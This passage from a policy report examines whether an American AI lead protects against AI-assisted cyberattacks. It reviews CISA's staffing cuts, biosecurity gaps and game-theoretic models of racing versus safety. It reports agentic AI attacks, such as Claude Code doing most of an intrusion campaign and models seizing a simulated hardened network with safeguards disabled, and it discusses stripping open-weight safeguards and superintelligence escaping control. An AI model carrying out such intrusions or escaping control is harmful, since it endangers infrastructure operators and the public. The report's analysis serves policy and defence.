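American agencies gave a similar account. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian agency for cyber defence, said it had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. MeriTalk reports that, in CISA's view, the tools let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but did not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they targeted.

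The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, the best known of these tools. On 5 December it warned of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" on government, police and infrastructure worldwide. It said attackers exploit several small configuration mistakes together until they control a system (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

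Some of the victims were agencies of the United States, the leading AI power. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to break into the Agriculture Department, an unclassified CIA system and an FBI warrant database, according to a New York Times story summarised in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. American agencies have not publicly confirmed China's involvement, and China denies it.

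None of the three agencies has published a count of AI-assisted incidents. The private firm Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running tools of this type, though some may belong to legitimate testers. The agencies agree that attacks have increased, but published figures don't show whether they have risen by half or tenfold, or how many succeeded.

### What the lead did and did not prevent

These attacks suggest that the defenders' problem in the autumn was not a shortage of advanced models. The attackers used models months behind the best and exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. A lead protects against attacks that require a more capable model than attackers can get. If cheap models are good enough to try old passwords on thousands of systems, extending an American lab's lead by another six months won't make those systems safer.

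Attackers can also use the leading models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with AI agents doing about 80 to 90 per cent of the work. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes this as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. For an attacker with access to the leader's best public model, L is zero until the company notices and closes the account. Mythos Preview carried less of this risk because Anthropic let few people use it.

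Still, losses might have been worse without the head start. If attackers had found the PHP flaws in August, they could have used them for ten weeks with no patch available. The 271 Firefox flaws would have been valuable to any intelligence service. The autumn attacks used no new flaws, perhaps partly because the American lead kept the best flaw-finding models away from most attackers for months. But that protection was limited. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google had already confirmed one case of attackers using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

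Software flaws also matter more than the autumn warnings suggest. They were the starting point for 31 per cent of breaches in the latest annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, up from 20 per cent a year before, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. A head start that removed every flaw would be well worth having, but it could have prevented at most about three in ten of those breaches, and fewer if the attackers had found another way in.

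VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, as VulnCheck infers, or that Glasswing is working as Anthropic intends and owners are installing the patches before attackers can use the flaws. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison with similar flaws that people found without Mythos, which VulnCheck doesn't provide.

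British incident totals also don't establish whether early access protects networks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, including 80 of national significance. Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* puts the previous year's figures at 429 and 204. That is a large fall if the NCSC counted the same way in both years. But Glasswing began more than halfway through the later year, and the count ended just before attacks rose.

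Better records could show how much the lead contributed. For each serious incident, investigators would need to publish how the attacker got in, whether a patch existed and for how long, and which AI model the attacker used. If most break-ins involved old passwords, a longer lead would have done little. Installing patches faster would have helped if most involved flaws that already had one. Only break-ins through unknown flaws, by attackers with models nearly as good as the defenders', would show that the lead had been too short.

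Glasswing's expansion also allows a comparison, because the first 50 partners got Mythos about eight weeks before the next 150. If Mythos protected the first group, serious break-ins through those partners' own software should have fallen relative to the second group's during those weeks, after adjusting for earlier differences between the groups. The result might be inconclusive because eight weeks is short and such break-ins are rare, but the companies already have the data.

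Researchers could also measure how soon other people find the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's record rose from two in early September to about 1,650 two months later, out of 7,349 published findings. VulnCheck thinks the number rose because findings waited too long and other people found and fixed the flaws first. If honest researchers can rediscover so many flaws within months, attackers presumably can too, and a secret list of unrepaired flaws soon loses its value as a defence.

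On present evidence, the lead protected well-staffed software makers and, through them, their users. It did little for organisations with old systems and weak passwords, which suffered most from the attacks the agencies described.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, offers three reasons in Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025) why cyberattacks have caused plenty of harm but no catastrophe. Systems on which lives depend usually have fail-safes, the most dangerous tools have stayed with states that have reasons for restraint, and techniques that help attackers have generally helped defenders too. He thinks AI could undermine the last two, and worries most about powerful tools reaching new people. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which kept one such tool with fairly careful users for a while, but it can't restrict another company's open-weight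 model.

Attackers can also adopt AI faster than defenders. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, blames organisational limits more than technical ones. A hospital that lets an AI agent change its network risks shutting down something patients need, so it has to test the agent and agree on rules first. Attackers can skip those steps because they don't care what breaks. If attackers take one month to put a new model to use and defenders take a year (invented figures), defenders who get the model six months earlier will still start using it five months after attackers do.

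Defenders will probably have to let automated systems make some decisions. According to MeriTalk, the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the first infection. The FBI now recommends that systems cut off stolen accounts and isolate infected machines automatically, and that staff review the decision afterwards.

Many experts expect defenders to do better in the long run. Developers can search new code for flaws before they release it, when attackers can't yet see it, and each repair protects against every attacker. If software makers repair flaws faster than they create them, attackers should eventually run short of flaws to exploit. But people make new configuration mistakes every day, and some old equipment can't take updates. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain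 whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* that the UK would end up "in a far better situation", but that organisations unable to use AI for defence would suffer in the meantime.

Recent tests suggest that this transition will get harder. On 1 December the UK's AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

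The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC stressed that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports.

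If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, attackers could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027, and could remove any safeguards it has. The basic precautions that would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks may no longer be enough by then. Britain's response, a national automated defence system called Cyber Shield, is a five-year programme, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

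## Defensive work that a strong AI industry does not do

The organisations that suffered most from the autumn's attacks lacked the staff, money, authority and procedures to prevent, withstand and recover from them. A country can have the world's best AI companies and still be short of this defensive capacity, because those companies mainly defend their own products and paying customers.

### Why the market undersupplies defence

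An organisation that pays for security bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that an attack on a water utility would cost the utility $2 million and everyone who depends on its water another $20 million. A security programme costing $300,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) Then:

utility's expected saving = (0.05 − 0.01) × $2 million = $80,000 a year

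everyone's expected saving = (0.05 − 0.01) × $22 million = $880,000 a year

The programme is worth almost three times its price, but the utility would lose $220,000 a year by buying it. A sensible manager would turn it down unless a regulator required it or someone else helped to pay.

Real attacks also impose costs on many organizations besides the target. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine, through a remote login that required only a password. The attack cost UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, about $3 billion that year, and hospitals and pharmacies across the country struggled for weeks to get paid. But UnitedHealth could easily have afforded a second login check, and its own losses would have justified one many times over, so some failures come from carelessness rather than bad incentives.

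Small operators often can't pay at all. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, quotes James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who met a large state's association of water utilities. He said many of its members had about 12 employees, one of whom did cybersecurity in his spare time. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. For a utility with 3,000 customers, the programme in the example would add $100 a year to each bill.

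AI could shrink this problem by making defence cheaper. If better tools cut the programme's price to $70,000, the utility would buy it in its own interest. But AI also makes attacks cheaper, and someone at the utility still has to install the tools and act on what they find.

Companies also share too little information about attacks. A company that reports an attack helps others prepare, but it risks lawsuits and bad publicity. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about threats lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November, according to Utility Dive.

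Finally, no company has the authority to warn, compel or coordinate everyone. Microsoft can write a patch for Windows but can't make a hospital install it. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws. It can also make internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable machines so that CISA can warn them. But it mostly has to persuade private companies to act, and the armed forces aren't responsible for protecting them all. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who used to work on cyber policy at the Pentagon, told McKay that defending all American networks is "explicitly not the mission of U.S. cyber forces".

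The administration accepts much of this argument. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress that Meta and Google couldn't be expected to face foreign governments' hackers alone. "They're fighting an army," he said, according to Mangalorean's *US to rebuild cyber agency amid rising threats*.

### Who does the work

Several organisations share the defensive work, and private firms do some of every part of it.

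| Function | Who performs it | What the market leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | CISA, the FBI and the NSA; security firms for their customers | Organisations that are nobody's customers |
| Incident reporting | Victims, who report to CISA and the FBI | Reports that would embarrass the victim |
| Repair at small operators | The operators, with help from states and CISA's regional advisers | Operators without money or specialists |
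| Model testing | Developers, CAISI and Britain's AISI | Tests by people with no stake in the result |
| Recovery | Operators and CISA; the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for disasters | Preparing for many failures at once |

Senator Elissa Slotkin gave an example of the first function at a hearing in November 2026. In July, CISA identified a threat to water systems and briefed states including Michigan, according to MeriTalk. A security company could have found the same threat but would have had no commercial reason to brief utilities that had never hired it.

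Also in July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source developers coordinate the repair of software flaws. It addresses a real weakness, since Project Glasswing had left volunteers with thousands of findings they couldn't handle. But Gold Eagle relies on existing federal powers and resources, so it can prioritize repairs but may not add people to make them.

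Incident reporting is weakest for AI itself. A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyberattacks, but no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They add that the voluntary accord of September 2026 doesn't require notifying a regulator and sets no deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, is working on ways for the government to receive such reports, but it can't enforce them.

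Governments spend little on testing AI models. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI at $15 million and of Britain's AISI at almost $90 million, or about 4 cents per American and $1.30 per Briton. British developers released one notable model in 2025 and American developers released 59, so CAISI had about $250,000 for each American one.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. AISI also pays for outside research, and the NSA and other American agencies fund their own model tests. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA is also helping to build a classified system for deciding which models need government scrutiny. Still, British taxpayers fund some of the most useful public tests of American models, including December's test on a simulated company network. The United States benefits from that work but does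 not control what AISI tests or when.

### What happened to CISA

According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), Congress had funded 3,732 jobs at CISA before the cuts, but not all of them were filled. News reports often mistakenly give that figure as the number of employees.

| Date | Funded positions | People on staff |
|---|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 3,732 | 3,395 |
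| End of September 2025 | 3,732 | 3,178 |
| End of March 2026 | not yet published | 2,285 |
| 2027 (proposed) | 2,865 | – |

CISA therefore lost 1,110 people in 18 months, or 33 per cent of its staff. Former officials said about 1,000 had gone by the middle of 2025, which seems to conflict with the figure for that September. Probably many who had accepted buyouts had stopped working but were still on the payroll. Others were laid off or retired early, and some reportedly moved to immigration enforcement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. More left in 2026 during a 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

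The administration asked for a CISA budget of $2.38 billion for 2026, $495 million less than in 2025, but Congress cut $268 million instead. Lawmakers also directed CISA to keep as many staff as the budget paid for, according to Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026).

The size of the cut proposed for CISA in 2027 depends on the baseline. The request of $2.49 billion is $386 million below the 2025 budget, which is the comparison behind the $385 million that senators quote, but only $118 million below what Congress provided for 2026. The White House's *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the president's budget, puts the cut at $707 million, but AFCEA reports that adjustments and transfers reduce the net cut to about $385 million. Some of the transferred money would pay for duties that CISA doesn't have now. Congress has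 not settled the 2027 budget, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

The proposal would also remove 867 funded positions. Critics found this hard to reconcile with the administration's promises to hire, and Brooking called it "deeply confused". But the 2,865 remaining positions would be 580 more than the number of people CISA had in March, so the administration could cut the 867 positions and still hire hundreds of people.

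The change in CISA's work matters more than the loss of staff. The 2027 proposal would cut about 240 penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into an infrastructure operator's network to find its weaknesses. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this is about 60 per cent of the programme. CISA would also lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities, and three-quarters of the budget for a network of intrusion sensors at infrastructure companies. The proposal would add $66 million for equipment and software to protect federal networks, and 53 new state coordinators. It would shift CISA towards defending the government's own computers and away from helping small operators, which have the most trouble buying help elsewhere.

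Some of that shift has already happened. In late August 2026 CISA stopped offering infrastructure operators six kinds of free security assessment. The agency called the services redundant, but McKay reports that it was also short of staff and resources.

### The case for a smaller agency

The administration's main complaint is that CISA strayed from its task. White House officials say in the budget that the agency was "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", referring to its work against false claims about elections and Covid-19. According to the Associated Press' *Senate committee advances Trump nominee to lead cybersecurity agency* (2025), CISA officials respond that in 2020 they only helped states tell social media companies about misinformation and never told the companies what to do about it.

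That dispute explains little of the proposed cut, since CISA's election security programme had 14 people. The administration has a better argument about other jobs. The 2027 proposal would abolish 223 positions in a chemical plant inspection programme whose legal authority had lapsed, and 63 in bombing prevention and school safety, which the administration considers work for the states. Another 301 positions were vacant. With the election team, these come to 601, a large share of the total, and few of them involve stopping hackers. Chemical plants and schools still need protection, though, and the states may not replace what CISA did.

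Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA and the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, told Slotkin at his confirmation hearing on 19 November, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." UnitedHealth's missing login check and the autumn attacks that basic precautions would have stopped support his point. But it doesn't follow that CISA's present budget is too high. LoSapio declined to say whether it should rise or fall, and said that as an outsider he couldn't assess the effect of the cuts, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. He promised to study the gaps and ask for money if CISA needed it.

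The third argument is that fewer skilled people with AI tools can do the same work. The government's Tech Force programme has hired nearly 500 engineers from private companies in less than a year, though they work across many agencies. AI might also save money on penetration tests. Cutting 240 of them would save $19.3 million, or about $80,000 each. In AISI's simulated network, a typical run by OpenAI's best model cost $168. Even if a safe test on a real utility cost 50 times as much, CISA could do nine or ten for the price of one current test.

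CISA would still need people to get the utility's permission, keep the model from shutting off a pump and help the utility's staff fix the weaknesses it found. The administration's argument would be stronger if it had proposed using the savings to test more utilities, but the 2027 request plans for fewer tests.

CISA's leaders have also contradicted the argument. In a memo to staff on 5 November 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, wrote that the loss of personnel had "limited CISA's ability to fully support national security imperatives". He said about 40 per cent of jobs in key areas were vacant, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Early in 2026 he told Congress that CISA needed "the right workforce — not a larger one", according to HSToday's *Acting CISA Chief Defends Workforce Cuts, Declares Agency ‘Back on Mission’* (2026). The two statements could both be true if CISA had lost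 the wrong people, but then the cuts were badly aimed.

### The rebuilding of 2026

The administration began to change course in March, when Nick Andersen, who had replaced Gottumukkala in February, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. In June CISA was making nearly 200 job offers, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Mullin told Congress that month that CISA had about half the staff it needed and should hire about 600 people, which would take a year. Those figures are inconsistent, because doubling a staff of 2,285 would take far more than 600 hires.

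Hiring was slow. In September, at least 250 people with provisional offers were still waiting for security clearances or other final steps, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*.

On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected more than 400 others in the coming months and was exempt from the usual hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that officials didn't say how this would change the agency's total size. If all 600 came on top of the March figure and nobody else left, CISA would have about 2,885 people, almost exactly the number of positions in the 2027 request. That would reverse about half of the loss and leave the agency with some 500 fewer people than in September 2024.

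EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that the same announcement put the White House's cyber staff under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, without setting a completion date. It also promoted measures already under way, including a rule that federal agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. That rule directly addresses slow repair, but it doesn't apply to hospitals or water utilities.

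CISA launched the CI Fortify programme for such operators on 5 May. It asks them to prepare to keep essential services running during an attack, according to The Washington Times (2026). Australia, Canada and Britain are taking part. In the Australian version, operators list their industrial control equipment, plan how to disconnect it temporarily from other networks and prove that they can rebuild it, AFCEA reports. This is a practical form of deterrence by denial, since an attacker gains less from breaking into a water plant that can run while disconnected. But the operators have to do most of the work, and those with one part-time security employee will most need the advisers that the 2027 budget would cut.

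On 26 October CISA published a strategy, "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". It commits the agency to finding and removing intruders already inside important networks, and to focusing on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most harm. CISA will "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", meaning general preparation for any kind of emergency, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA must start reviewing its services by 25 December and produce an implementation plan by late April 2027. It has not said which services it will scale back (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

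It makes sense for an agency that can't protect everyone to set priorities, but ranking each site by the harm its own failure would cause may undervalue small operators. An automated attack on 500 town water systems at once would matter to national security, even though the failure of any one of them hardly would. Their operators often use similar equipment and make similar mistakes, so a tool that works against one system may work against many.

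### Whether the cuts made attacks easier

Nobody has shown that they did. The available evidence is mostly about CISA's work and suggests that the agency helped less. Besides Gottumukkala's memo, it includes accounts from companies and local officials, who told a senator about "reduced responsiveness and support" (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA also lost David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

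It is harder to tell whether less help led to more break-ins. AI-assisted attacks increased from September 2026, after CISA had lost a third of its staff. But they also rose in Britain, where American staffing cuts can't explain them. Cheaper attack tools probably account for much of the increase in both countries, though the cuts could still have left American victims less prepared.

On 20 August five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the cuts at CISA. They wrote that "little is known about the impact" of the cuts on CISA's services (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). The GAO confirmed the next day that it had the request and was deciding whether to accept it. The lawmakers asked how the workforce changed, which activities suffered, what data CISA uses to plan its staffing and whether its hiring matches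 its mission. Good answers would show what CISA stopped doing, but not necessarily how many attacks succeeded as a result.

The GAO has already examined FEMA and found that staff cuts and poor planning had jeopardised the agency's ability to do its main jobs, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson* (2026). FEMA's staff fell by 13 per cent between September 2024 and March 2026, much less than CISA's, but FEMA may depend more on having many people in the field.

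CISA could learn more by comparing the operators it stopped helping with similar operators that kept their assessments or paid for private ones. If serious break-ins rose faster in the first group, the lost help probably mattered. Operators that can afford private tests are usually better protected anyway, so the agency would have to adjust for that.

Cutting $118 million from CISA's 2026 budget would lose money if it raised the risk of a large attack even slightly. One attack cost UnitedHealth alone about $3 billion in 2024, so raising the yearly chance of another like it by 4 percentage points would cancel the savings. Attacks that large are too rare for anyone to detect a 4-point change within a few years, so Congress will have to decide on CISA's budget without knowing whether the cut would raise the risk that much.

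### Defence against biological attack

The market leaves similar gaps in biosecurity. AI companies train their models to refuse to help people make dangerous viruses, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. An attacker would still need the biological material, and one way to get it is to order DNA from a company that makes it to specification. These companies can screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. Screening costs the seller money and sometimes loses it a sale, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Many large sellers screen voluntarily, but an attacker can order from one that doesn't.

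The federal government has tried to spread screening through its research grants. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework telling federally funded scientists to buy only from sellers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and his AI Action Plan that July called for enforcement instead of sellers' voluntary assurances. Even a well-enforced rule tied to grants doesn't cover buyers who have no federal funding.

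A Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction used to run much of the work on detection. Its staff fell from 223 in September 2024 to 137 in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then broke up the office in the 2026 budget, moving an $84 million programme of biological support to FEMA and the centre that looks for early signs of outbreaks to the department's headquarters.

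The White House's 2027 budget, published four weeks earlier, would instead put the whole office inside CISA. CISA would also run BioWatch, which tests the air in more than 30 American cities for dangerous germs. If Congress agreed, some of these programmes would move twice in two years, the second time into an agency that is still replacing its staff.

Vaccines depend on government money too. AI may help scientists design a vaccine faster, but unless someone pays for it, no company will keep a factory ready for an outbreak that may never come. In August 2025 the health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus more quickly than any other type. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines protected poorly against infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and that the money would go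 to other kinds.

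## How racing changes the care that developers take

Racing could also make AI models more dangerous. Developers need time to test a model and fix its faults, and a developer that fears losing may skip some of that work. People who want a bigger American lead and people who want to end the race both use this argument, and both can find support in the same piece of mathematics.

### A race between two developers

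*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

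A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds the other winning. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Its options are:

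follower's payoff from letting the leader win = s(1 − e)

follower's payoff from overtaking = just under s − D

The follower gives up if s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader's own payoff from winning is s, so it picks the highest level that does not tempt the follower to overtake:

leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and D/e

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent.

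| Lead (D) | Chance of disaster, e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, disaster is certain when a team takes no precautions, so these percentages are not forecasts. A lead of 1 is just long enough for the leader to take every precaution and still beat a rival that takes none. If full precautions took a year, a six-month lead would be 0.5.

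### A bigger lead or a less hostile rival

Anthropic's case against a neck-and-neck race follows from the formula. When neither developer leads, D is zero, and any enmity reduces the safety level to zero. The case for cooperation also follows, because halving enmity allows as much extra care as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

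Extending the lead and reducing enmity can conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that tighter export controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also anger Beijing enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The safety level then falls from 0.4 to 0.375, so the controls have made the race slightly more dangerous despite the longer lead. Sharing technology may reduce enmity, but it also shrinks the lead.

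Sharing safety methods is a partial solution. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share AI alignment methods in the same way, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. But some alignment methods also make a model more useful, so sharing them might still narrow the leader's advantage.

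### More competitors and less information

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, and if every team knows the others' capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five.

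A national lead may not make American companies careful, because a company's nearest competitor may well be another American company. A 12-month lead over China doesn't let OpenAI slow down if Google is a few weeks behind it. Washington could impose the same rules on both companies, which it can't do to Chinese developers. Without such rules or an agreement among the companies, the national lead does little to make them more careful.

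Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take the most care when they know the least. For two fully hostile teams whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both know everything. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to skimp on safety, because doing so probably won't change the result, but a team that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to.

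Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race, so the developer with the higher score doesn't always win. The chance of winning is σ(m × the gap in scores), where σ is the curve CAISI uses to compare models and m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A developer that leads by 0.2 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1 and a 98 per cent chance if m is 20.

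They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Openness can reduce the danger if countries learn that they are far apart and compete less, or increase it if they learn that they are close and take less care. In one set of simulations, openness was safer than secrecy when m, the measure of how decisive the race is, was below 6, and secrecy was safer above that. Kreps's hope that openness will calm the race is therefore more plausible if a small lead doesn't decide the winner.

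Secrecy can also be dangerous, as Emery-Xu and colleagues show with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned this was wrong, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

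In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laboratory that is behind can also lose control of what it builds. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked when countries will use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind holds back unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile, a larger gap makes the race riskier, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for could therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese developers more reckless.

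### A lead that nobody spends

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions, because it values a wide victory no more than a narrow one. Real governments and companies usually prefer a wide one. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that took only half the precautions its lead allowed would raise the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that such a fire was improbable, but some still worried until the first test was over. The government pressed on partly because it feared a German bomb, though Germany was nowhere near building one. The Americans did not slow down even when their lead had become enormous.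 Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, says the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build "a healthy lead" so that it can "cash in" part of that lead for alignment work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. A lead lets a president slow down, but Trump has cited the race as a reason not to.

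### The case against racing

Many supporters of racing think that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. That depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for a catastrophe much worse than losing the race. In their model, a country can pause, which is safe, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers.

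In a simplified version, two countries are equally capable. A safe win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C. A country that races always beats one that pauses. If both race or both pause, each wins half the time.

| What the countries do | Payoff to the first country if C = 1 | If C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The first races, the second pauses | 0.70 | 0.10 |
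| The first pauses, the second races | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

C is the ratio of a disaster's harm to a win's benefit. When C is 1, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When C is 5, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. The best response to a rival's pause switches from racing to pausing at a C of about 2.3. Someone who thinks a disaster could mean human extinction will put C far higher than that.

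In the full model, which allows for countries of unequal strength, Roussel and colleagues find that the two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. They also find cases in which a leader who is likely to win anyway pauses, while the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. As in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's work, a longer lead then makes the leader more careful but does not remove the danger from the follower.

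The situation in the last column is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back but only if the other does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that those who favor racing should see the race as a trust dilemma. They say racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments know it. But if so, rivals have a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. To get so far ahead of every rival, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

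Their third danger is a coup at home. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and could use it to seize power and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. A race would also favour secrecy and haste, which would make it harder for Congress or the public to set limits beforehand.

This argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, and many people in Washington want no more than that. Even for people who do expect one, much depends on how likely a loss of control is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on that, and one of their own examples shows why a government might race anyway. In it, American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing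 control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so building it is the smaller risk.

That conclusion reverses if American restraint would cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, or if haste would raise the American risk above 20 per cent. So the important unknown is how much China's choice depends on America's.

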